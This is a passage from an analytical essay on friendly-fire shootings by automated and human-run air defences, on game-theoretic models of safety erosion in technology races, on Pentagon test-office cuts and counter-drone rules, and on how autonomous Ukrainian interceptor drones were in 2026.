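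The Defense Science Board says IFF had already performed badly in many exercises before the shootings, and its task force was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. An Army briefing after the shootings recommended running Patriots manually and making every effort to stop batteries from operating alone, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

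People also misidentified targets in the same war when no Patriot computer was involved. The crew of an American jet mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq hours earlier, and its air-defence crews were expecting a counter-strike. Iran had not closed its airspace, so flights were taking off from Tehran's airport as usual.

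The battery was a Tor-M1, a short-range missile system on a tracked vehicle (Binnie, 2020). After moving it, the crew failed to realign its radar properly. The German broadcaster DW reports that Iranian investigators found a 107-degree error in the directions the radar displayed. At a distance of ten kilometres, an error that large makes an aircraft appear about 16 kilometres from its true position. Even a crew that knew the airliners' routes would have had trouble matching the track to one of them.

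The crew also could not reach its command centre. The crew mistook the airliner for a threat and fired twice without approval from senior officers, according to The National's *Iran says misaligned radar led to Ukrainian jet downing*. Iran's final report in March 2021 concluded that an air-defence unit had misidentified the aircraft (Werfelman, 2021, *Mistaken Identity*).

The crew's alignment error made the radar give false directions, and people then decided to fire. An automatic check against a known landmark might have caught the misalignment. This account comes from an Iranian investigation of Iranian forces, so it deserves some caution, particularly where it blames a single crew.

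### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and both survived. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind a second jet.

The crew of the Gettysburg had mistaken the two jets for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023, and that night they launched drones and missiles earlier than the crew expected. Observers on the ship thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and somebody tagged the jets as "unknown", according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Believing that no friendly aircraft were still flying gave the crew the wrong base rate, because any approaching track would then almost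 certainly be hostile, however poor the radar data.

Better information should have corrected this mistake, but several sources of it had failed:

- **IFF.** The ship's system had broken down several times during the deployment, and the people on watch did not know it was faulty that night.
- **Data link.** Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier in the evening.
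- **Radar.** The ship had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and an early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble of its own.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the IFF problem came partly from software and also affected the Navy's other Aegis ships. The Navy has spent more than $55 million fixing Aegis deficiencies since the shooting.

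The captain ordered the shots, and the investigators called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group for only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. After a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", the officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

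The public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", meaning subordinates challenging a superior's mistake. It does not mention the faulty equipment. The fuller investigation makes a stronger case that both people and equipment failed, since a working IFF system would have identified the jets.

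### Three American jets over Kuwait

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in another case of friendly fire on the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran. CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six aircrew survived, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident (CENTCOM).

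The "air defences" that shot down three US F-15Es may have been a human pilot rather than a missile battery. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on a US official's account, that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired at all three jets. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before, so the defenders had good reason to fear that another attack would get through. It is not clear whether the F-15Es had their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment switched on.

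Iran claimed to have shot down the F-15Es itself. Iranian pilots later said instead that their low-level raid on an American camp had confused the Kuwaitis into firing on the jets (Janes). Nobody has confirmed this, though an attacker would clearly benefit from causing such confusion. In June, sources in CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) still described the loss as Kuwaiti friendly fire.

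If the report about the pilot is right, this was not a failure of automated defence. It is still a useful comparison, because it suggests that misidentification can happen even when a trained person controls every shot.

### What automation contributed

The table sorts the main causes of the five air-defence shootings. A dash means the cause was not prominent in the findings above.

| Aircraft | Threshold | Identification | Interface | Training | Human error |
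|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Captain sought proof that it was harmless | Airliner taken for a fighter | Track number reused | – | Crew misread height and speed |
| Tornado | Self-defence rules too permissive | Broad missile criteria; IFF fault | – | Trust in the system; little work on false alarms | – |
| F/A-18, 2003 | – | False missile track | "Ready" led to automatic fire | Trust in the system | Officer overlooked the automatic mode |
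| Flight 752 | Crew fired while expecting an attack | Airliner taken for a threat | – | – | Radar misaligned; no approval to fire |
| F/A-18, 2024 | – | IFF and data-link faults | Watch unaware of the IFF failure | Little practice with the carrier group | Captain's decision; no prompt cease-fire |

Failed identification is the only cause that appears in all five cases. The table cannot show how common each cause is among mistaken shootings generally, because it contains only a few well-known disasters. It also leaves out mistakes that somebody caught in time.

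Automation's clearest effect on the people involved was automation bias, which Hawley defines as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. It makes operators less watchful and more inclined to accept the machine's recommendation. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's team to study the shootings, described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Before the 2003 war, the Patriot community's motto was, in effect, to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Tests had already shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this.

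A human check helps only if it adds information. In the earlier example, with 100 hostile tracks among 10,000, an operator might have a separate source that is also right 95 per cent of the time. If the operator fires only when both sources indicate a hostile track, the defence engages about 90 hostile tracks and 25 friendly ones, and the chance that a target is hostile rises from 16 to 78 per cent. If the operator simply accepts the computer's label, the defence still fires at 495 friendly aircraft.

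This calculation assumes that the two sources make their mistakes independently. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little independent information, because the missile symbol and the missing IFF reply both came through the Patriot system. The captain of USS Sides had a separate radar and correctly assessed the contact, but he trusted Aegis and so didn't share his assessment.

The Army later taught Patriot crews to question the system's classifications and added more oversight of firing decisions. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

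### The cost of holding fire

A defence that waits too long can also get people killed. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the jet but did not expect Iraq to attack an American ship, and the ship's Phalanx gun was on standby. When an unidentified aircraft approached the Vincennes in the same waters a little over a year later, its captain, Rogers, had a recent example of what could happen if he did not fire.

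Drones make it harder to tell friend from enemy, since both sides may fly similar aircraft over the same base. On 28 January 2024 a drone launched by an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. Officials initially told reporters that the defenders may have mistaken it for an American drone returning at about the same time. A later preliminary assessment suggested that the militia's drone had flown too low for the base to detect, so mistaken identity remains only a possible explanation.

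Restrictions imposed after a mistake can also leave people unprotected. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18 in 2003, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get permission first, so the order in effect took the Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to launch no more missiles that the batteries needed to stop.

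The value of an extra check, like the decision to fire, depends on the base rate. Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 tracks are hostile, as they might be in a mass attack after friendly aircraft have left the area. With *L* = 10 and *F* = 90, firing on the computer's label alone lets 495 weapons through and hits five friendly aircraft, for a total loss of 5,400. Requiring a second source to agree almost eliminates the mistaken shots, but it lets about 965 weapons through and raises the loss to nearly 9,700. The check also takes time, which could let still more through. Hawley, who spent years warning against the Patriot's automatic mode, accepts that a large ballistic missile attack may require that mode, because operators who trust the system too little could be overwhelmed.

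## Does competition make states accept less testing and weaker limits?

An enemy may attack during an extra year of testing, just as it may during an extra check before firing. Suppose two rival states are each developing an automated defence, and each must choose between testing it fully and fielding it early. Each cell of the table lists the first state's payoff first.

| | Second state tests fully | Second state fields early |
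|---|---|---|
| First state tests fully | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First state fields early | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second state tests fully, the first gets 4 by fielding early and 3 by testing. If the second fields early, the first gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by testing. The first state therefore does better by fielding early, whatever the second does. The second state has the same payoffs, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both states field early and get 2, although each would get 3 if both tested fully.

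A weapon fielded without full testing may also misfire on its owner's forces. Suppose any state that fields early loses 2 points this way. Fielding early then earns 2 points against a rival that tests and 0 against one that doesn't, while full testing earns 3 and 1, so full testing is better whatever the rival does. The same is true for any self-inflicted loss larger than 1 point, which is the value of the head start in this game.

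But officials act on the loss they expect, and without tests they may badly underestimate it. If they expect a loss of 0.5 from misfires and the true loss is 2, they will field the weapon early and regret it. They may also give little weight to harm to outsiders. If the weapon shoots down a foreign airliner, the deaths reduce the state's payoff only to the extent that its government cares about them or has to pay compensation.

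### A race for a single prize

Real programmes can skip some tests and keep others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team decides how much safety to give up. The paper is about the race to build the first powerful AI, but says the model could apply to other technologies that greatly reward whoever finishes first.

Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, and 1 − *e* if a rival does. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team values a rival's success as much as its own, to 1, where it dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

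Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. That is enough for even the weakest team to overtake a fully careful leader when *μ* is below 1, but usually not when *μ* is 10. So *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning, instead of losing to an equally careful rival, is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the team gains *seε*/*μ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has only made a disaster more likely, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The two balance when

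*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. A team in a crowded race probably won't win, so it has less to lose by being reckless.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

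| Teams | *μ* | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Reducing enmity between teams or giving skill a greater role always lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged. The risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, so a reckless winner is likely only when every team is weak. When all teams know each other's capabilities, how safely the leader acts depends on its lead over the second team, so a close race is dangerous even between two strong teams.

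More teams usually mean more risk. But when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, extra teams reduce the risk because they make a weak winner less likely. With *μ* = 6 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

### Adding luck

In that model the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck in a race between two states. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, the first state wins with probability

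1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

They call *m* the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.5 wins 62 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 92 per cent when it is 5 and more than 99 per cent when it is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because states are tempted to cut corners only if doing so reliably improves their chance of winning. Luck also changes the effect of information. In the main example, which assumes strong enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, two closely matched states that know each other's capability quickly become more careful, while a state that doesn't know its rival's capability may still gamble.

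Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Each state then controls only part of the overall safety, and its caution partly benefits its rival. If both states' safety counts equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability, each state's safety falls by up to 45 per cent.

Their historical cases illustrate the model but don't test it. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and would soon have hundreds. In 1961, Washington learned that the Soviets had four, while the United States had 40. This shows that a state can rush because it wrongly believes it is behind. But they cite only the number of missiles built, so we can't tell whether the Americans skipped safety work to build them.

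### Weapons that can be tested and replaced

Some of these assumptions suit air defence. Testing delays a weapon, and enmity between Ukraine and Russia is high. Both sides field their weapons, so the version in which either state can cause an accident fits better than the one in which only the winner can.

The model's assumption of a single prize fits automated defence badly. A better interceptor may give a state an advantage for months, until the attacker changes its drones. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that a state developing the next fighter jet or tank has little reason to cut many corners, even against a bitter rival, because it loses little by coming second, a condition they call low enmity. A country whose power stations are under attack may lose much more by waiting. That loss is damage that accumulates every night, but the model treats it as the result of a rival's victory.

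But the same researchers also expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an improved version of an existing one, as many air-defence upgrades are. High decisiveness makes a race more dangerous, which counteracts the safety benefit of low enmity, so the model gives no clear prediction for an ordinary upgrade.

In both models, a disaster ruins the outcome for everyone equally. The Patriot shootings of 2003 instead harmed the coalition that owned the batteries, which is closer to the 2-point penalty in the opening game. Commanders could restrict the weapon afterwards and engineers could change it, which neither model allows. This chance to correct mistakes makes early fielding easier to defend for a $2,500 interceptor drone, which a crew can try out over empty fields, than for an automatic gun beside an airport, where a mistake could destroy an airliner before anyone fixed the software.

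Whether a state is ahead or behind may also affect how much risk it accepts. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a moderately hostile state that is behind does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. A very hostile state that is not far behind takes the risk. Ukraine seems to meet the conditions for taking that risk in its search for an interceptor that can catch jet drones, although using an unproven interceptor may also be sensible when the alternative is to let the drones through.

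### Can safety erode without an arms race?

Scharre treats spending and safety as separate questions in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. On spending, he cites an estimate that the Pentagon put $5 billion into AI-related research and development in the 2020 budget year, about 0.7 per cent of a budget of more than $700 billion. Doubling that sum in a year would have raised the whole budget by only 0.7 per cent, whereas Wallace associated arms races with growth of more than 10 per cent.

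The Defense Department has since proposed a budget of $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Growth from $700 billion to $1.5 trillion in seven years averages about 11 per cent a year. If prices rose by 4 per cent a year, real growth was about 7 per cent, which is between Wallace's normal range of 4 to 5 per cent and his range for an arms race. Growth in the final year could well be above 10 per cent, but that budget is only a proposal, and Wallace's test also requires a rival's military spending to be growing abnormally for the same reason.

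These totals don't show how much of the money is for AI. To add 5 per cent to a $1.5 trillion budget, AI spending would have to rise by $75 billion, or 15 times the 2020 figure. Scharre's claim about 2021 therefore looks sound, but it would be a mistake to apply his 0.7 per cent to 2026. It is less clear whether American military spending as a whole now meets Wallace's definition.

Scharre thinks that, whatever the size of the budget, officials who believe they are in a race may skip tests to field AI before a competitor does. Military institutions already tolerate many accidental deaths. Accidents accounted for nearly 32 per cent of deaths among US service members between 2006 and 2020. Officials also can't accurately weigh the risks of a new technology if they skip the tests that would reveal them.

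His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to take off vertically. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow around the rotors. That airflow later contributed to a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme manager said that a funding deadline had taken priority over complete testing. Schedule pressure can therefore weaken testing, but in this case it came from a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival.

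Some pressures favour higher standards. Commanders want weapons they can trust, and military specifications often make equipment sturdier than its civilian equivalent. But Scharre doesn't think slow procurement offers much protection. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first idea to first deployment, yet the Pentagon put it into production before its first test flight.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

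The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently assesses whether major weapons work before troops receive them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office in May 2025. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that affected the department's ability to deploy the best systems rapidly. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that he presented the decision as a way to save $300 million a year.

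Reports of the size of the cut differ because some count all the office's staff and others count only authorised civilian posts. The office had 94 people at the time, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), and Hegseth wanted to reduce it to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, a cut of about half. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, found that the order cut authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, a reduction of 76 per cent.

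Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes the findings of the GAO's report, published on 30 June 2026. The office's oversight list had held between 237 and 266 programmes for four years, then fell from 265 to 173 in the 2025 budget year. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing, so the fall overstates the loss of scrutiny. But staff told the auditors that they now had to cover more weapons, often outside their fields, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare.

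Faster programmes were already getting little oversight. By February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 active projects in a scheme that lets the armed services skip some of the usual steps when buying weapons. It had received $10.6 million in the 2024 budget year to expand that oversight. Staff warned that the services could use such schemes to avoid operational and live-fire tests required by law.

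The auditors found a higher risk of undiscovered faults but no confirmed case of one reaching troops. Such cases would take time to appear, and a smaller test office is less likely to find them.

It is also hard to say how far competition caused the cut, because saving money was a stated reason and a government can want that without any rival. Hegseth stated his priorities more clearly in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that troops are in danger when they lack a weapon they need. They are also in danger when their weapon has a hidden fault, so skipping tests can move risk from the programme office to the battlefield.

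In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to explain why the office had removed its public reports from its website. A defence official had said that foreign adversaries could use the reports and AI tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The concern is reasonable, since attackers do study defences this way, but some of the reports had been public for years, so an adversary could already have copied them. The law also requires the office to post its annual reports online. Military Times quotes Gabe Murphy of the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense as saying that Congress now has much less information about projects such as Golden Dome.

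### Counting delay as a risk

On 28 September 2026, two days before he created Project Agincourt, Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the use of counter-drone systems. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that officials who review these systems must now treat delay as an operational risk. ExecutiveGov gives the main rules:

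- A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
- Officials will issue interim or conditional approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk.
- Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work.
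- If an official has not answered within 30 days, the person who made the request must notify the secretary's office.

There is a good argument for counting the harm done by delay when deciding how much to test. Suppose a second safety review takes two months, during which drones would do $1 million of damage that the new system could prevent. If the review has a 1 per cent chance of finding a fault that would otherwise do $50 million of harm, it prevents $500,000 of harm on average, which is less than the damage done during the wait. An official who would be blamed for an accident, but not for drone damage during the review, may order it anyway.

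Now suppose the second base is next to a busy airport, and the chance of finding such a fault is 10 per cent. The review saves $5 million and is well worth the delay. The memorandum allows for the review if officials regard the airport as a material change. They should, because a hostile label is much less reliable when most tracks are friendly, even if nobody has altered the weapon.

The new rules could also create the opposite bias, because an official with doubts may find it easier to approve than to refuse. A refusal requires a signed explanation to a task force whose purpose is to get counter-drone systems into use, while an approval apparently does not.

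The department attached several safeguards. Its press release, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces, states that the memorandum does not change the rules on when forces may use these systems or authorise any compromise of public safety. Officials are not to count a purchase as a success unless operators have the training and permission to use the system lawfully and safely. The department's inspector general had also announced a review of how the services test, buy and use counter-drone systems, in the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026). (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.)

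Hegseth's corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, removed references to a deputy general counsel who was to have coordinated legal help (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Completed legal reviews now go to the department's lawyers through the task force's own legal adviser, and officials must record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction". The changes that Vincent describes affect who handles the legal work and give the task force a larger part in the process, but they neither tighten nor relax the safety reviews. Federal agencies also agreed in November to counter unauthorised drones without compromising civilian safety (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*).

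The main reason for the hurry was a surge of unauthorised drones over American bases and other sensitive sites, some reportedly in coordinated swarms. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma at the start because the Pentagon would want these systems just as urgently if China and Russia tested their own defences thoroughly.

### Evidence from other countries

Much of what Americans say about testing in Russia and China is prediction. Scharre quotes the National Security Commission on AI, an official American body, which thought both countries would probably field AI systems after less rigorous testing than the United States would. He also notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents than American ones. This suggests a greater tolerance of risk, but it isn't evidence about air defence or the effects of competition. American officials have sometimes described safety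 and ethics as a burden their adversaries don't have, and such beliefs can encourage a race whether or not they are true.

Ukraine relies partly on combat to find faults, such as its interceptor drones' trouble with the cold, but it still requires formal approval for new models such as the Alexa Spatium. This requirement is only weak evidence of caution, because a shortage of engines would have held back production anyway.

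Israel departed most clearly from tested conditions when a shortage of Arrow interceptors led it to use David's Sling and Iron Dome beyond their original purpose. Its commanders would have had the same reason to do so even if Iran had spent years testing every missile.

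## Does the demand for speed remove human decisions and risk unwanted escalation?

If a radar detects a drone 20 kilometres from a power station, the drone arrives in about 389 seconds at 185 km/h, or about 111 seconds at 650 km/h. If 100 of the faster drones arrive together and one operator has to approve every shot, the operator has about a second for each.

The operator can't spend all of that time deciding, because an interceptor also has to fly to its target. At 300 km/h, an interceptor launched from the power station would take a minute to meet the drone five kilometres away.

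| Drone's speed | Time to reach the power station | Time left to decide on a launch |
|---|---|---|
| 185 km/h | 389 seconds | 232 seconds |
| 650 km/h | 111 seconds | 23 seconds |

The second drone is three and a half times as fast but leaves only a tenth of the time for deciding, because the interceptor takes a minute in both cases. Ukraine's mobile gun teams have lost a similar share of their reaction time. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that faster drones can cut it from about a minute to as little as six seconds.

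A hundred jet drones at one site is an extreme case. In the attack that began on the evening of 28 November 2026, Russia launched 140 drones at Ukraine from several directions, 93 of them jet-powered, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Ukraine also has thousands of air-defence teams to share the work, but a special forces soldier who helped to develop Ai-Petri, a Ukrainian jamming system, says that in mass attacks teams chase the same drone while others go unopposed. He adds that operators start to lose concentration after 15 to 20 minutes, although an attack can last for hours (Obozrevatel's *"Стратегическое решение"*).

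Ai-Petri's developers want software to divide targets among the defences and assign radio frequencies so that Ukraine's jammers do not disrupt its own interceptors. The software is in experimental use in Kyiv, Odesa and Zaporizhzhia, with limited coverage, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Developers of Ai-Petri electronic warfare system move away from hardware*. Operators and commanders are supposed to stay in control, but with only a second per drone, they could set general priorities and hardly check each assignment.

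### Jamming and the shortage of pilots

Ukraine's interceptors mostly depend on a live link to their pilots, the Kyiv Independent reports, and Russia tries to break it. Russian forces jam the signals, feed the interceptors false satellite-navigation data, and fit some of their own drones with infrared emitters to dazzle the operators, according to Spider's Web's *Obrona powietrzna to finansowe samobójstwo. Nowe maszyny właśnie to zmieniły*.

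The link can also fail without Russian interference. When SpaceX cut off Starlink satellite terminals that Russian forces were using without permission, some Ukrainian units on the same network also lost their connection, and parts of the front could not intercept drones (Military Times). In October, restrictions on American satellite services exposed the same dependence, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026). An operator in Ukrainian military intelligence told the news site 24 Kanal that his unit cannot catch jet drones when its connection slows (*Мисливці за "Шахедами"*).

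A drone that can steer itself over the last few hundred metres no longer needs its link to an operator there, and one that can also find its own target may not need the link at all. Russia has the same incentive to build such drones. The intelligence unit says that operators can now steer more Russian drones, including jets, by remote link, though coverage is still patchy. *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications* (Safronov, 2026) reports that by early November Ukraine had set up large-scale jamming in Kyiv against these remotely steered drones. If the jamming works, Russia will have a stronger reason to build drones that choose targets without an operator.

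Ukraine is also short of pilots. DroneXL's *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* (2026) describes a neurologist and a graphic designer learning to fly interceptors at a secret range north of Kyiv. People involved in the programme said in April that bringing thousands of teams up to standard would take months (Reuters' *Inside Ukraine's drive to defeat the dreaded Shahed drone* (2026)).

Remote control is one way to get more from each pilot. The military intelligence operator says one person can switch among five or ten launch positions and fly from whichever is best placed. But this makes the defence more dependent on the communications link. Automating the final approach reduces that dependence and shortens the training new operators need, according to Brave1.

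### How autonomous were interceptor drones in late 2026?

Reports of "autonomous" interceptors often conflate terminal guidance, which steers the drone into a target that an operator has already confirmed, with target selection, which is the decision about which object to attack. A drone that has only terminal guidance still needs a human to make that decision, however much of the flying it does.

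Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that an interceptor had shot down a Shahed in the Kharkiv region with 95 per cent of the process automated (Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*). A human still made the decision to use force. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Украинские дроны начали самостоятельно сбивать "Шахеды"*, the operator chose the target and ordered the attack, and the interceptor then flew to the Shahed, recognised it and steered into it.

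Other makers describe a similar division of labour. The ZIRKA interceptor detects targets up to a kilometre away and, once the operator confirms one, tracks it while the pilot adjusts the closing speed. Its developer says that an upgraded version destroyed a Geran-5 flying at about 400 km/h (Militarnyi's *Upgraded ZIRKA Interceptor Drone Destroys Geran-5 at 400 km/h* (2026)). The defence ministry says that the LITAVR interceptor leaves only the speed to the pilot in the final approach (*Defense Ministry speaks about Ukrainian LITAVR interceptor drone with homing system*). In July a news report with a video of LITAVR described it as the first fully autonomous interceptor of its type, able to take off and pursue a target by itself (RBC-Ukraine's *В Україні показали роботу першого повністю автономного перехоплювача дронів*). Such a demonstration doesn't show that crews use this ability in combat.

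Makers' claims warrant caution. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones* that eight Ukrainian firms said last winter their interceptors were ready for jet drones, but combat showed they were not. Some makers' own figures suggest that automation was still rare in the first half of the year. DroneXL (2026) reported in June that SkyFall's interceptors had made "dozens" of AI-assisted strikes since November, among thousands of interceptions. Even 99 AI-assisted strikes out of 2,000 interceptions would be less than 5 per cent.

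Users' accounts are more modest. Spider's Web reported in March 2026 that operators still flew most interceptors by hand. A Ukrainian identified as Phoenix told Military Times that "our pilots mostly operate manually" because the AI features sometimes fail. When 24 Kanal visited the military intelligence unit, its crews were using two kinds of interceptor. Pilots flew one kind all the way to the target and detonated it alongside. The other kind locked on and closed in by itself after the pilot pointed out the target.

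A sergeant in a Ukrainian drone regiment says that computer vision spots small targets faster than a person, but that its performance depends heavily on the weather. He says the hardest part comes earlier, when the crew must get the drone to the right area and find the Shahed (Delo.ua's *Дроны начинают сбивать "Шахеды" почти самостоятельно*).

In late 2026, people probably still chose nearly every target, while software flew the last stretch in a growing but unknown share of interceptions. Ukraine shot down 77 per cent of jet drones in the week of 22 to 28 November, up from 57 per cent in late September. The published figures combine the results of aircraft, missiles, guns, jamming and drones, so they do not measure automation's contribution to the improvement.

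The value of an operator's confirmation also depends on how long the operator has to look. An interceptor that detects a drone one kilometre ahead and gains on it at 50 km/h takes 72 seconds to reach it. If the two approach head-on at a combined 1,000 km/h, the operator has less than four seconds. Both cases count as having a human in the loop, but in the second the operator can do little more than accept what the software has marked.

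### The American targeting doctrine of 2026

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes drones that steer themselves over the last 500 metres, thinks competition will lead armies to let AI make decisions. He told NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that if Russia lets AI make decisions in attack and Ukraine refuses to do so in defence, "we've lost". For now, people select the targets for his company's drones, which mainly strike objects on the ground.

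American military planners have adopted a similar argument. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine for joint targeting, the procedures by which American forces decide what to fire at. The document is unclassified but not public. According to Bloomberg, whose reporters reviewed it, the planners write that the speed of war and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". They expect to move from systems in which a person starts each action (human in the loop) to systems in which AI starts each action and a person monitors (human on the loop).

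The same doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas", and leaves commanders responsible for what their forces do. It calls for ethical guidelines but does not provide any.

When Bloomberg asked about the revision, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the doctrine if the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing the present. Even so, the official's statement is true only if "AI" is defined narrowly, since Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot can already select and engage targets in their automatic modes.

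The doctrine's argument is strongest for a ship under missile attack, where waiting for approval may mean losing the ship. It is much weaker for a planned strike on a building, because the building stays in place however fast the enemy's software is, so an hour's delay may do no harm.

### How automatic responses could feed on each other

Political scientists call it a security dilemma when one state's attempt to protect itself makes its rival feel less safe. The rival arms in response, and both can end up worse off even if neither wanted to attack. The dilemma is worse when a rival cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. LITAVR is an example of this difficulty, since Ukraine's defence ministry says it can also attack ground targets.

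Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, asked how America would respond if its competitors turned to "Terminators" that made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the possible result an "arms race in speed", in which each side removes people from decisions to keep up with the other. Leaders could then lose control of escalation, because an accident such as firing on a friendly or civil aircraft might set off a chain of responses before anybody had time to intervene.

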